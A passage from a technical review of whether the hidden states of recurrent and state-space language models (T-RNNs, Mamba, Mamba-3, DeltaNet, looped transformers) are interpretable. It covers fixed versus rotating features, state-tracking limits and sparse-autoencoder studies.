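| The same, without the output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 77.2, 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Content and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 76.6, 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates (a vanilla network) | 140.9 | 126.1 | 73.3, 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

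Removing the matrix from the content did almost no harm, and it improved both perplexities by about three points. Earlier researchers had tuned the settings for LSTMs, so the settings should have favoured the full network. Removing the state from the gates as well raised perplexity to 82.9 in the large network and lowered the translation score by 1.2 points. Both changes are much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the LSTM, which was 0.2 for perplexity and 0.1 for translation. Levy and colleagues don't report this variation for the reduced versions, so small differences between them mean little.

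The version in the second row is the relevant one for fixed features. Its cell is a weighted sum of $W_c x_s$ over all past words, with positive weights, so each cell coordinate matches the same pattern at every lag. Unlike in a one-layer T-LSTM, its gates can still depend on what it has stored. On these tasks, an LSTM could therefore stop moving content between cell coordinates without losing accuracy, as long as its gates still depended on the state. But the gates also let coordinates affect each other, so a high value in one may mean that a matching word occurred or that other stored information caused the gates to keep more of it.

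### Recurrent units as weighted automata

Peng and colleagues offer a different reason to think such networks readable. A weighted finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a weight that depends on the symbol. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the automaton's score for the string is the sum over all paths:

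$$\text{score}(x_1 \dots x_t) = \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{s=1}^{t} \text{weight of move } s$$

Peng and colleagues call a recurrence rational if a weighted finite-state automaton can compute the value of every unit. T-RNNs qualify because a two-state pattern detector can compute each unit. Single-layer quasi-recurrent networks, the first version of simple recurrent units and the slow context units of Mikolov and colleagues also qualify. The later version of the simple recurrent unit may not, because its gate is a nonlinear function of its own stored value. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that LSTMs and GRUs don't qualify either.

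The machines can be very large. A quasi-recurrent unit that looks at the last $K$ words needs on the order of $2|\Sigma|^{K-1}$ states, where $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a window of two, that is about 20,000 states for one unit. In the paper's words, the result has "more conceptual value than practical".

A rational network also need not have fixed features. A vanilla network without its squashing function is rational even if its matrix is a quarter turn, because the matrix entries can serve as weights for moves between units. Fixed features reduce the number of paths through the network. In an element-wise network, a word from three steps ago reaches a given unit along one path, because content stays in the same unit. In a network of 216 units with full matrices, it can start in any unit and pass through any others on the way, which makes about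 ten million paths. Matrix multiplication adds them up easily, but there are too many for a person to read individually.

The automaton view did help with design. Peng and colleagues built a network from a four-state machine that detects single words and pairs of words, including pairs separated by other words. With 10 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 66.3 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 69.2 for the version that detects only single words. They also replaced the sum over paths with a maximum. A unit's value then comes from one best path, so a reader can trace it to particular words. This change raised the single-word detector's perplexity modestly, from 69.2 to 71.7.

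### Is there evidence that people can read these networks better?

Bradbury and colleagues claim that their hidden states are "more interpretable" because the channels stay independent over time. Their evidence is one plot of the last layer of a sentiment classifier as it processes a film review. The review opens with praise, and most units keep a steady value until the phrase "not exactly a bad story", where they reset. They recover about 40 words later, when the reviewer recommends the film to everyone.

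A change in the review's tone is visible in the plot of the raw units. Most of the units change together, though, so the plot doesn't show that single units have separate meanings. The LSTMs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied also stored sentiment along a stable direction, although their individual units looked hard to interpret. Independent channels might make such a direction easier to see, but one plot with no LSTM for comparison can't establish that.

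None of the studies here makes the comparison that would settle whether element-wise networks are easier to read than classical ones. A researcher would need to train one of each, with the same size and text and about the same accuracy, and fit the same probes to both. The researcher could then check whether one probe for grammatical number works at every lag, how many units have a recognisable meaning, and how precisely an edit to the state changes the choice of verb. The networks of Levy and colleagues would suit this test because they differ from LSTMs in one part at a time, but the published comparison covers only accuracy.

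### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Most recent work on reading Mamba adapts tools made for transformers. These tools usually examine the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds its output to. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tests whether three findings about transformers also hold for Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. The findings are that adding the average difference between two sets of activations can steer a model's behaviour, that simple probes can extract sensible predictions from intermediate layers, and that probes can recover a correct answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. These experiments test whether the vectors passed between layers are readable, and they can succeed even if the coordinates of the recurrent state change meaning.

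Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also analyzed the residual stream. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. For each of 12,288 features in a small Mamba, they looked for the feature in Pythia, a small transformer, that was active on the most similar set of tokens. Similarity was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba features were "aligned" with a transformer feature by this measure.

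The percentage doesn't yet support the claim that the two models learned the same concepts. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for "aligned" at an overlap of 0.35 after seeing that all the best overlaps lay between 0.23 and 0.41. Even the best-matched pair was active together on only 41% of the tokens that activated either feature. Two unrelated features that are each active on about half of all tokens would have an overlap of about 0.33. The researchers leave a baseline from random pairs to future work.

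One Mamba feature in the study was active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title. Its closest match in Pythia was active only on line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suspect that Mamba combined unrelated things because its state is limited. But the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 entries, nearly three times as many as Mamba's, and a larger dictionary can separate more cases, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

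Another approach works because the recurrence has a simple form. Once the gates are known, the state is a sum with a separate term for each past token, much as in Balduzzi and Ghifary's Theorem 1. *LaTIM* (2025) uses this to break down the computation of Mamba and Mamba-2 by token, so that tools for studying attention apply to them. This shows which earlier tokens affect a later one, but doesn't by itself show what the model stored about them.

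### Features inside the recurrent state

A few studies look at the state itself. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained small Mamba models to memorise pairs of symbols and return the second when given the first. The raw hidden state had no clear pattern, but the stored pairs appeared when the researchers projected it into a table with a row and a column for every symbol in the vocabulary. The model had compressed this large table into a smaller state and could decompress it when needed. Even with a diagonal update and a task with a known answer, the state's individual coordinates were unreadable.

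Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tested whether learned features can replace what a model writes to its memory. Mamba-2 and similar models write a small update into their state at every token. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries, or atoms, have the same form as these updates. He then replaced one of the model's updates with the matching atom and let the model continue. If the atom captures what the model wrote, the final predictions should change less than if the update is deleted.

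In Mamba-2, replacing part of the recurrent state with a learned feature, or atom, changed the predictions less than deleting that part in 88.1% of 2,500 cases. The typical change, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.97 with the atom, 1.62 with deletion and 2.32 with a random atom. Learned features can therefore replace parts of a recurrent state with some success, but deletion is a weak baseline, and a change of 0.97 means the replacement is far from perfect.

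The same method gives a rough comparison between models that keep their features fixed and models that don't. Gated DeltaNet updates its state by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf{T}})\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where $k_t$ is a key that says where to write and $v_t$ is the content. The factor $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf{T}}$ erases some of what the state already holds along the new key. Because keys rarely run along a single axis, this mixes coordinates, and the updates for different tokens generally don't commute. If fixed coordinates made features easier to find, we would expect better results in Mamba-2.

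The results don't follow that pattern. The share of replacements that beat deletion was about the same, averaging 89.8% per atom in Gated DeltaNet. The typical cosine between an atom and the model's closest write (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.262 in Gated DeltaNet and 0.058 in Mamba-2. In Gated DeltaNet, an edit designed to make a chosen word appear raised the share of continuations containing that word from 33% to 100% for words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

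The models differ in size, training and the form of their writes, so this doesn't show that mixing helps. Young attributes the difference in alignment to the form of the writes, and he designed the edit for Gated DeltaNet's gates. A larger model with the Gated DeltaNet update also failed the replacement test, where atoms did better than deletion only 48% of the time. Fixed coordinates are not the main factor in whether this method works.

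His formula for Gated DeltaNet predicts how an atom in the state will change the score of a later word from the product of the forget gates since the write and two dot products. For eight atoms, the median fit between prediction and measurement was 0.98 out of 1. The formula ignores the erasing factor, but it is accurate when the atom is nearly orthogonal to the keys of later tokens, because those tokens then barely change it. The network can mix its coordinates, but the features whose effects are easiest to predict are the ones that stay nearly fixed.

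It is also unclear whether the atoms are the model's own features. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the atoms came back in nearly the same direction, though the same general kinds of atom recurred in similar numbers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, work on transformers has still not addressed how recurrent states store information or whether their features overlap.

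### Why fixed coordinates may not be enough

The simplest obstacle to reading fixed features is that one coordinate can carry several concepts. Suppose a row of $W$ in a T-RNN responds to both plural nouns and past-tense verbs. Strong typing guarantees that the unit matches the same pattern at every lag, but a value of 1 could still mean either concept. Sharing coordinates is useful when a network needs more features than it has units. This sharing is why researchers use sparse autoencoders, and why *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) intervenes on subspaces of Mamba's activations.

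A less obvious problem is that stacking layers can make a feature's meaning depend on its age again. Bradbury and colleagues note that an element-wise recurrence only delays the interaction between channels until the next layer, which combines them all through a matrix. Suppose two first-layer units both receive $+1$ for a plural noun and 0 for other words. The first has a constant gate of 0.9 and writes 0.1 of the new value, while the second has a gate of 0.3 and writes 0.7. A second-layer unit computes its feature by subtracting the second unit's value from the first's.

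| Steps since the plural noun | Slow unit | Fast unit | Second-layer feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 | −0.600 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.210 | −0.120 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.063 | +0.018 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.019 | +0.054 |

Neither first-layer unit ever changes sign, but the feature that the second layer computes from them is negative for a recent plural and positive for an older one. Its meaning is fixed in terms of the first layer's units but not in terms of the words. Such a feature can be useful because it indicates how long ago the noun appeared. The guarantee for a single layer therefore doesn't extend to a deep network, and even the small Mamba in the study by Nagaraj and colleagues has 24 layers.

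Input-dependent gates also make a network harder to interpret. In Mamba, the current token determines how fast the state decays, where the layer writes new content and which direction it reads along. A fact may stay in the same place in the state while the read direction changes with every token, so knowing where the fact is stored isn't enough to tell whether it affects the current prediction.

Researchers can at least record the gates as explicit numbers, though this is no advantage over LSTMs, which have explicit gates too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) studies Mamba's gate, and *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* examines how the gate opens disproportionately at boundaries, such as line breaks and the start of a text. The gate shows how much a layer kept or replaced, but not which facts. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* also found that more than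 one set of components could account for the behaviour it traced.

### Readable networks that move their content

Some researchers have made the opposite choice and designed networks for readability that use a full matrix at every step. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, gave each character of the alphabet its own matrix and its own vector:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

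The network has no gates and no squashing function. With 216 units and 27 characters, it scored 1.58 bits per character on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.59 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. It did worse on a larger and more varied collection, scoring 1.36 against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. The design also suits only small alphabets, because a separate 216-by-216 matrix for each of 10,000 words would require about 470 million parameters.

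Since the network is linear in its state, its prediction at step $t$ is an exact sum of contributions from all earlier characters. If $R$ is the output matrix, the character at step $s$ contributes

$$\kappa_s^t = R\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}$$

After "annual reve", for example, the next letter could be "n" for "revenue" or "r" for "reverse". The contributions from "reve" favour "r", but those from "annual" shift the prediction to "n". Each character's contribution depends on the characters after it and their order, but not on those before it. The reader has to follow the feature as it moves, and the linear form makes it possible to do this exactly.

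Without a squashing function, researchers can also choose the axes freely. Foerster and colleagues used this to explain completely how a 35-unit network counts nested brackets of two types. In the right axes, each bracket type has six slots, one for each depth from 0 to 5, and a 1 marks the current depth. Reading "[" moves the 1 for square brackets up a slot, "]" moves it down, and round brackets leave it alone. Another 12 slots hold the previous depths, which the task requires as output. Each slot has a fixed meaning, such as "two square brackets are open", and the network counts by moving the 1s between slots.

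Bernardy and Lappin (2022), in *A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing*, went further and removed the added vector too. In their unitary-evolution network, each word is an orthogonal matrix, and reading a word multiplies the state by it:

$$s_t = Q(x_t)\, s_{t-1}$$

Each word can rotate everything the network has stored, and the order of the rotations generally matters. Among linear networks, this is about the worst case for keeping directions fixed. Yet Bernardy and Lappin describe the network as open to inspection at every point, because the matrix of a phrase is the product of the matrices of its words. A reader can therefore calculate what a phrase does to any state without running the network on examples.

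They measured the strength of a word's effect by $\|Q - I\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the word's matrix and the identity. A word that doesn't change the state scores 0, and one that rotates it a quarter turn in one plane scores 4. They trained a 50-unit network to predict whether an English verb is singular or plural. Words that matter for agreement mostly had larger effects. A full stop scored 0.22 and "the" 1.44, while "is" scored 6.38, "which" 7.75 and a comma 8.35. The network's error rate stayed well under 1% with up to 12 misleading nouns between subject and verb, whereas an LSTM in earlier work became less accurate with each additional misleading noun, up to four, the most for which results were reported.

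A second task, in which the network predicts the right closing bracket among five kinds, gives the clearest explanation. An opening round bracket scored 14.79 and a closing one 14.85, so each turns the state a great deal. The matrix for the pair "()" scored only 0.06, because the closing bracket undoes the opening one's turn. Any completed pair therefore leaves the state almost exactly where it was. This explains why the network, trained on brackets nested up to three deep, remained accurate over long distances in strings nested up to ten deep. It also shows how a network that turns its features can work with a fixed output layer, since the features are back in their old directions when the network uses them.

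The English task has no such complete explanation. The matrices for singular nouns were mostly similar to each other, as were those for plural nouns, and the strength scores show which words change the state most. Neither measurement identifies where the state stores the subject's number between the subject and the verb, which researchers did find in the LSTM using probes.

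## What do fixed features cost, and why did rotation return?

The bracket-counting network of Foerster and colleagues kept its count by moving 1s between slots. Counting brackets is an example of state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of something that each input changes. Following a computer program also requires state tracking. For example, a program might set x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swap x with y, y with z, and x with y again. The final value of x is 2, but you can't know that without following every swap. A network tracks a state if one fixed decoder can read the right answer from the hidden state after every step, however long the input.

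Most recent recurrent layers use the linear update of a state-space model, $h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$. In an element-wise layer, $A(x_t)$ is diagonal, so each coordinate has one multiplier, which depends only on the current input. Three small puzzles show what these multipliers must be able to do.

### Odd or even

The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It can do this with a single coordinate that starts at 1, which it multiplies by −1 for every 1 in the input and leaves unchanged for every 0. The coordinate is then +1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd.

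Gates between 0 and 1 can't track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If every input is 1, the layer repeats the same update, $h \to ah + b$. When $a$ is below 1, the coordinate moves towards a resting value. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, it goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. When $a = 1$, it either stays still or changes by the same amount at each step. It never alternates, so the states for odd and even counts either become too close to tell apart or grow too large for the network's arithmetic.

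Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn proved this in 2024 for diagonal layers with non-negative multipliers, such as those in Mamba, according to *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026). The proof assumes finite precision and inputs of any length. In 2025, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extended the result to stacks of layers, also at finite precision. They showed that no number of layers can solve the puzzle unless at least one layer has a negative eigenvalue.

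The T-RNN has the same limit because its gates are positive. But Balduzzi and Ghifary's type rules allow multipliers of either sign, and a strongly typed network with gates between −1 and 1 could solve the puzzle. The limit therefore comes from the range of the gates, not from the fixed coordinates. Negative gates do make a coordinate harder to read, because anything else stored in it also changes sign with every 1.

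A real eigenvalue of −1 is enough to solve this puzzle, although *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one that needs rotation. The paper's solution turns a plane by 180 degrees for every 1 in the input. It says real eigenvalues can't express this update, but the turn is the same as multiplying both coordinates by −1. Shakerinava and colleagues tested a Mamba in which $2a - 1$ replaces each gate $a$, which extends the range down to −1. After training on strings of up to 60 symbols, a single layer was still more than 90% accurate at length 1,000, the longest they tried.

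### Counting in threes

Suppose the network has to report the remainder when the number of 1s in its input is divided by 3. If every input is 1, its state must cycle through three values. A real multiplier can't produce this cycle. The state converges if the multiplier is below 1 in magnitude, grows without bound if it is above 1 in magnitude, stays constant or drifts if it is 1, and repeats every two steps if it is −1.

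A turn of 120 degrees works, moving the state from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.87), then to (−0.5, −0.87), then back to (1, 0). The decoder takes the dot product of the state with each of these three vectors and picks the vector with the largest result. The two coordinates can also be written as one complex coordinate, which each turn multiplies by $e^{2\pi i/3}$. The turn must also depend on the input. S4D has complex multipliers but applies the same ones to every symbol, so a 0 turns the state as much as a 1 does.

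Here, the state turns because the fact has changed, and the same three read directions give the right answer at every step. Balduzzi and Ghifary object to a different kind of movement, in which a fact stays the same while its direction moves. That happens here only if the network stores something else, such as the subject's grammatical number, in the same plane. The network can avoid this by storing it in a plane that doesn't turn.

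A rotating state can keep count even as it fades. If each step also shrinks the state by 1%, about 0.004% of its length is left after 1,000 steps, but its angle is the same as it would be without the shrinking. The count is lost only when the state becomes too small for the computer to represent accurately, or when new content is too large for it to be detected.

### Three cups

Suppose a ball is under the leftmost of three cups. Swapping the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, moves the ball to the right end. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle. Diagonal matrices commute, so multipliers alone can't distinguish the two orders. Neither can any updates that become diagonal in a shared basis.

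The added term $b(x_t)$ can make the order of inputs matter, but it doesn't help with such puzzles at finite precision. Suppose one input changes $h$ to $-h$ and another changes it to $2 - h$. Applying the first and then the second gives $h + 2$, so the state grows without limit as the pair repeats. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, a single diagonal layer with complex multipliers can track a set of reversible changes if and only if their order doesn't matter. The proof allows any functions for the multipliers, the added term and the decoder, so a more powerful output layer wouldn't help.

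### What stacking layers changes

A second layer solves the cup puzzle. Every shuffle of three cups is an optional swap of the left and middle cups, followed by zero, one or two cyclic moves (left to middle, middle to right, right to left). For instance, swapping the middle and right cups is the same as swapping the left and middle cups and then making two cyclic moves.

The first layer starts at +1 and changes sign with every swap. The second layer rotates by 120 degrees for each cyclic move, forwards if the first layer now holds +1 and backwards if it holds −1.

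| Shuffle | Layers after the first swap | Layers after the second swap | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–middle, then middle–right | −1, 0° | +1, 240° | Right |
| Middle–right, then left–middle | −1, 120° | +1, 120° | Middle |

Each layer's own multipliers still commute. The order matters because the first layer determines which way the second one turns.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that $k$ complex diagonal layers can track exactly those puzzles that split into a chain of $k$ parts, each insensitive to order. The three-cup puzzle splits into two parts and the four-cup puzzle into three. The five-cup puzzle can't be split this way, so no number of layers is enough. With sign flips alone, layers can track fewer puzzles. Two layers with negative gates can count modulo 4, like two digits of a binary counter, but counting modulo 3 needs a complex multiplier.

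Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) earlier studied layers with real updates that are either diagonal or the same for every input. As Shakerinava and colleagues summarise the result, these networks can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and threshold gates. If tracking five shuffled items lies outside this class, as is widely conjectured, these networks can't do it. The newer proof for diagonal layers doesn't need the conjecture, but it does assume finite precision.

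Training may not find a solution even when the model can represent one. Shakerinava and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models with complex multipliers of magnitude 1, called adaptive unitary state-space models. A one-layer model counted modulo 6 with more than 90% accuracy up to length 940. A two-layer model should be able to track three shuffled items, but none of the trained models did, even at length 100. When training started close to a hand-built solution, the model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those it had trained on. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network with a full matrix learned the task from a normal starting point and was still accurate at length 1,000. The unrestricted matrix that Balduzzi and Ghifary wanted to remove was a clear advantage on this task.

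It is unclear how much fixed features limit a network in practice. The proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, and Shakerinava and colleagues point out that many applications need only moderately long ones.

### Designs that rotate on purpose

Some designers added rotation to recurrent networks long before Mamba-3. In 2017, Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić proposed the Rotational Unit of Memory, which rotates the hidden state in a plane that the network computes from the current input and the old state. They reported that it did better than LSTMs at copying and recall. In 2018, Velici and Prügel-Bennett proposed RotLSTM, which applies a learned rotation to an LSTM's memory cell and improved its results on some simple question-answering tasks. Early state-space models such as S4 also had complex multipliers. Lahoti and colleagues write that Mamba and its successors dropped complex numbers because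 they didn't seem to help with language.

Mamba-3, published in March 2026, brought them back. It also changed how the layer writes its input, but in the simplest version the update is

$$h_t = \alpha_t R_t\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

As in Mamba-2, the whole head shares the gate $\alpha_t$, and the layer reads its state along a vector $C_t$. The new factor, $R_t$, rotates each pair of coordinates by its own angle, which the layer computes from the current token. The rotations commute because the coordinates are paired the same way at every step.

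The software never rotates the state. It turns the write and read vectors backwards instead, which is the trick that Rochau describes. Write $P_t = R_t \cdots R_1$ for the total turn up to step $t$. Leaving aside the fading, what the layer wrote at step $s$ affects the output at step $t$ through

$$C_t^{\mathsf{T}} R_t \cdots R_{s+1} B_s = (P_t^{\mathsf{T}} C_t)^{\mathsf{T}} (P_s^{\mathsf{T}} B_s)$$

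If the total rotation is 40 degrees when the layer writes a word and 130 degrees when it reads, the word's write vector should turn by 90 degrees in between. Turning the write vector back by 40 degrees and the read vector back by 130 gives the same dot product. Transformers use a similar method, rotary position embedding, to mark word order, but its angles depend only on position.

The frame moves here too, which affects where a researcher should look. In the simplest solution to the odd-or-even puzzle, the answer is in a state that rotates. In the version the software runs, the stored vector never changes direction. The answer is in the running total of the angles, which the model also has to carry forward, so a probe fitted to the stored vector alone would miss the answer.

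### What rotation does for Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues trained Mamba-3 on short sequences from three tasks and tested it on longer ones. In the arithmetic tasks, the model must compute the value of an expression modulo a fixed number. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 100 means perfect accuracy.

| Network | Odd or even | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
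| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Angles that depend only on position | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| No rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) added counting modulo 3, where Mamba-3 scored 95.3 with rotation and 0.8 without. They also built versions that still mix two coordinates at every step but have only real, positive eigenvalues, so they can't oscillate. These scored below 1 on counting modulo 3 and below 4 on the odd-or-even puzzle, so mixing coordinates is not enough for these two puzzles.

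The arithmetic scores are harder to interpret. One of the versions that can't oscillate reached 81.6 on arithmetic without brackets. Mamba-3 without rotation scored 49.0, compared with 1.5 in the experiment by Lahoti and colleagues, so the training set-up evidently affects scores on this task a great deal. Neither comparison includes a Mamba with negative gates, which should solve the odd-or-even task without rotation.

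Rotation helps much less with language. With 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on a set of standard tests, against 55.7% for Mamba-2, but rotation was only one of several changes. To isolate its effect, Liang and Song trained two sizes of Mamba-3 with and without rotation on 100 billion tokens, in passages of about 2,000 tokens.

| Model and measure | With rotation | Without rotation |
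|---|---|---|
| 187 million parameters, perplexity | 16.18 | 16.32 |
| 187 million parameters, standard tests | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 187 million parameters, long-text tests | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 444 million parameters, perplexity | 12.60 | 12.68 |
| 444 million parameters, standard tests | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| 444 million parameters, long-text tests | 13.2 | 10.6 |

Rotation lowered perplexity by less than 1% at both model sizes. It helped more on long texts, at least in the larger model. At both sizes, models with rotation also predicted books better at lengths beyond those used in training. The models without rotation remained stable at these lengths too, so a language model can work without rotation.

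But a model that has learned to use rotation depends on it heavily. Liang and Song took a trained Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters and set all its rotation angles to zero. Its perplexity on books rose from 21 to 68 with about 2,000 tokens of context, and from 21 to 851 with 64,000. Reversing the angles instead raised it to 1,527 on the longer texts. In separate tests, removing rotation from only some layers had little effect on recalling facts, such as which city belongs to which country, but it often made predicting the last word of a passage from its context much worse.

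Another of their experiments nearly tests whether a fixed read direction would work in a trained language model. They let the model process a long text normally, then changed how it wrote to and read from memory during the last 100 tokens.

| Change during the last 100 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6 |
| No rotation when writing | 186.3 |
| No rotation when reading | 250.9 |
| No rotation for either | 42.8 |

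When rotation is removed only from reading, the model reads along directions that no longer match what it has stored, and its predictions collapse. When rotation is removed from both writing and reading, recent writes and reads match again, but older content is still misaligned. In this model, the readout therefore has to rotate for the stored content to remain useful. The experiment changes every layer at once, so it doesn't show which facts a readout along a fixed direction would miss.

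Rotation may also keep old content from interfering with new content, as in the working-memory networks of Cueva and colleagues. In the unmodified model, the cosine similarity between the old state and the incoming update averaged 0.29 on the longest texts. Setting the rotation angles to zero raised it to 0.47 and increased the size of the state by about a quarter. But the model's other weights had adapted to rotation, so this result doesn't show that rotation developed in training because it reduces interference.

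### Updates that don't commute

DeltaNet multiplies the old state by the same erasing factor as Gated DeltaNet, $I - \beta\, k k^{\mathsf{T}}$, where the key $k$ has length 1. Erasing makes room for a new value under the same key. The part of the state along $k$ stays if $\beta = 0$, disappears if $\beta = 1$, and changes sign if $\beta = 2$. The sign change reflects the whole state across the hyperplane perpendicular to $k$.

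Even erasing can change the direction of a stored feature. Suppose the state stores "plural" along (1, 0), and the next token's key is (0.71, 0.71). With $\beta = 1$, the layer removes the part of the state along the key and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The feature has turned by 45 degrees, even though the update's only eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Two such updates commute only if their keys are parallel or at right angles, which is generally not true of keys learned from text.

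With $\beta = 2$ and a key along (1, −1, 0), the update is a reflection that exchanges coordinates 1 and 2, which swaps the left and middle cups. One DeltaNet layer can therefore follow any series of single swaps. A cyclic move is the product of two swaps, so if all six shuffles can occur as single inputs, one layer isn't enough at fixed precision, but two are. According to *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), four layers are enough for any number of cups, including the five that no stack of diagonal layers can track. All these results require $\beta$ to go up to 2. Standard DeltaNet, which limits $\beta$ to at most 1, can't even solve the odd-or-even problem.

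RWKV-7 has a more flexible update of the same general form, in which each coordinate has its own rate of decay and its own strength of erasing. Rochau includes both models among those that no fixed basis can make diagonal, except in special cases. *Complex KDA* starts from a third relative, Kimi Delta Attention, which multiplies each coordinate by its own gate and then applies DeltaNet's update. With non-negative gates, a single step can't rotate anything. But take the gates −1 and 1, $\beta = 2$ and a key along (1, 1):

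$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the quarter turn that made the plural noun look singular after two steps, but here it is deliberate. A single layer with both wider ranges learned to track three shuffled items on sequences far longer than those in training. When only one range was widened, accuracy on long sequences fell to the level of a network that tracks only whether the shuffle is odd or even.

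Ordinary language modelling again gained little. At 1.3 billion parameters, average test accuracy was 54.06% with the wider ranges and 54.09% without. The model still learned to use the wider ranges. Its gates started near 1, but complex eigenvalues appeared during training, mostly in the first two layers. Siems and colleagues don't yet know what these eigenvalues do there.

### Can a reader still find the features?

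| Family | What happens to stored content | What a reader needs to undo the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | It fades, at different rates in Mamba | No turn to undo |
| Diagonal layers with negative gates | Coordinates also change sign | The number of sign changes since writing, for each coordinate |
| Mamba-3 | Pairs of coordinates turn | The total angle since writing, for each pair |
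| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Kimi Delta Attention | Later keys erase, reflect or mix it | Every later update, in order, and no complete erasure |
| Rotational Unit of Memory | It turns in planes that depend on the state | The states along the way |

Mamba-3 is nearly as easy to follow as a network with fixed features, because the software already keeps the running angles. Rochau shows that a researcher can undo the rotation without inverting the decay, which would require multiplying old content by enormous numbers. In DeltaNet, a researcher can follow a known write forwards by applying each later update to it, but can't recover what an update with $\beta = 1$ has erased.

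Most widely used models belong to the harder group. Siems and colleagues list Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.8-Next and OLMo Hybrid among recent language models with Gated DeltaNet layers. Those they list with Kimi Delta Attention include Kimi K3, Ling-3.0-flash and models from Upstage and Z.ai. Lahoti and colleagues mention large models from Nvidia and Tencent in connection with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Neither list includes a model with Mamba-3's rotations, so in practice fixed features have mainly been replaced by erasing along learned keys. Many of these models also contain attention layers, which look up earlier tokens directly. Kimi K3 has one for every three recurrent layers, so a fact about an early word can reach a later prediction without passing through the recurrent state.

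## Does the problem recur in language models that loop their layers?

A standard transformer has no recurrent state. Attention lets it look up earlier tokens directly, and each of its layers has its own weights. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. It therefore repeats its update on the same words, rather than once for each new word as a classical recurrent network does. If the block rotates a feature on each pass, a direction that means "plural" after one loop could mean something else after three.

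### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers, the prelude $P$, encode the text. A core $R$ of four layers then runs $r$ times, and two closing layers, the coda $C$, produce the prediction:

$$e = P(\text{text}), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad \text{prediction} = C(s_r)$$

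The starting state $s_0$ consists of random numbers. The encoded text $e$ enters again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. At 32 loops, the eight-layer model has an effective depth of 132 layers. The training signal travelled back through only the last eight loops, a similar limit to the one often used when training classical recurrent networks.

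*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a model trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro has no prelude or coda and runs its entire stack four times. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. The text enters only once, as the starting state. The output layer predicts the next token after every loop, and the training objective includes all four predictions. On most benchmarks, the two versions match standard transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

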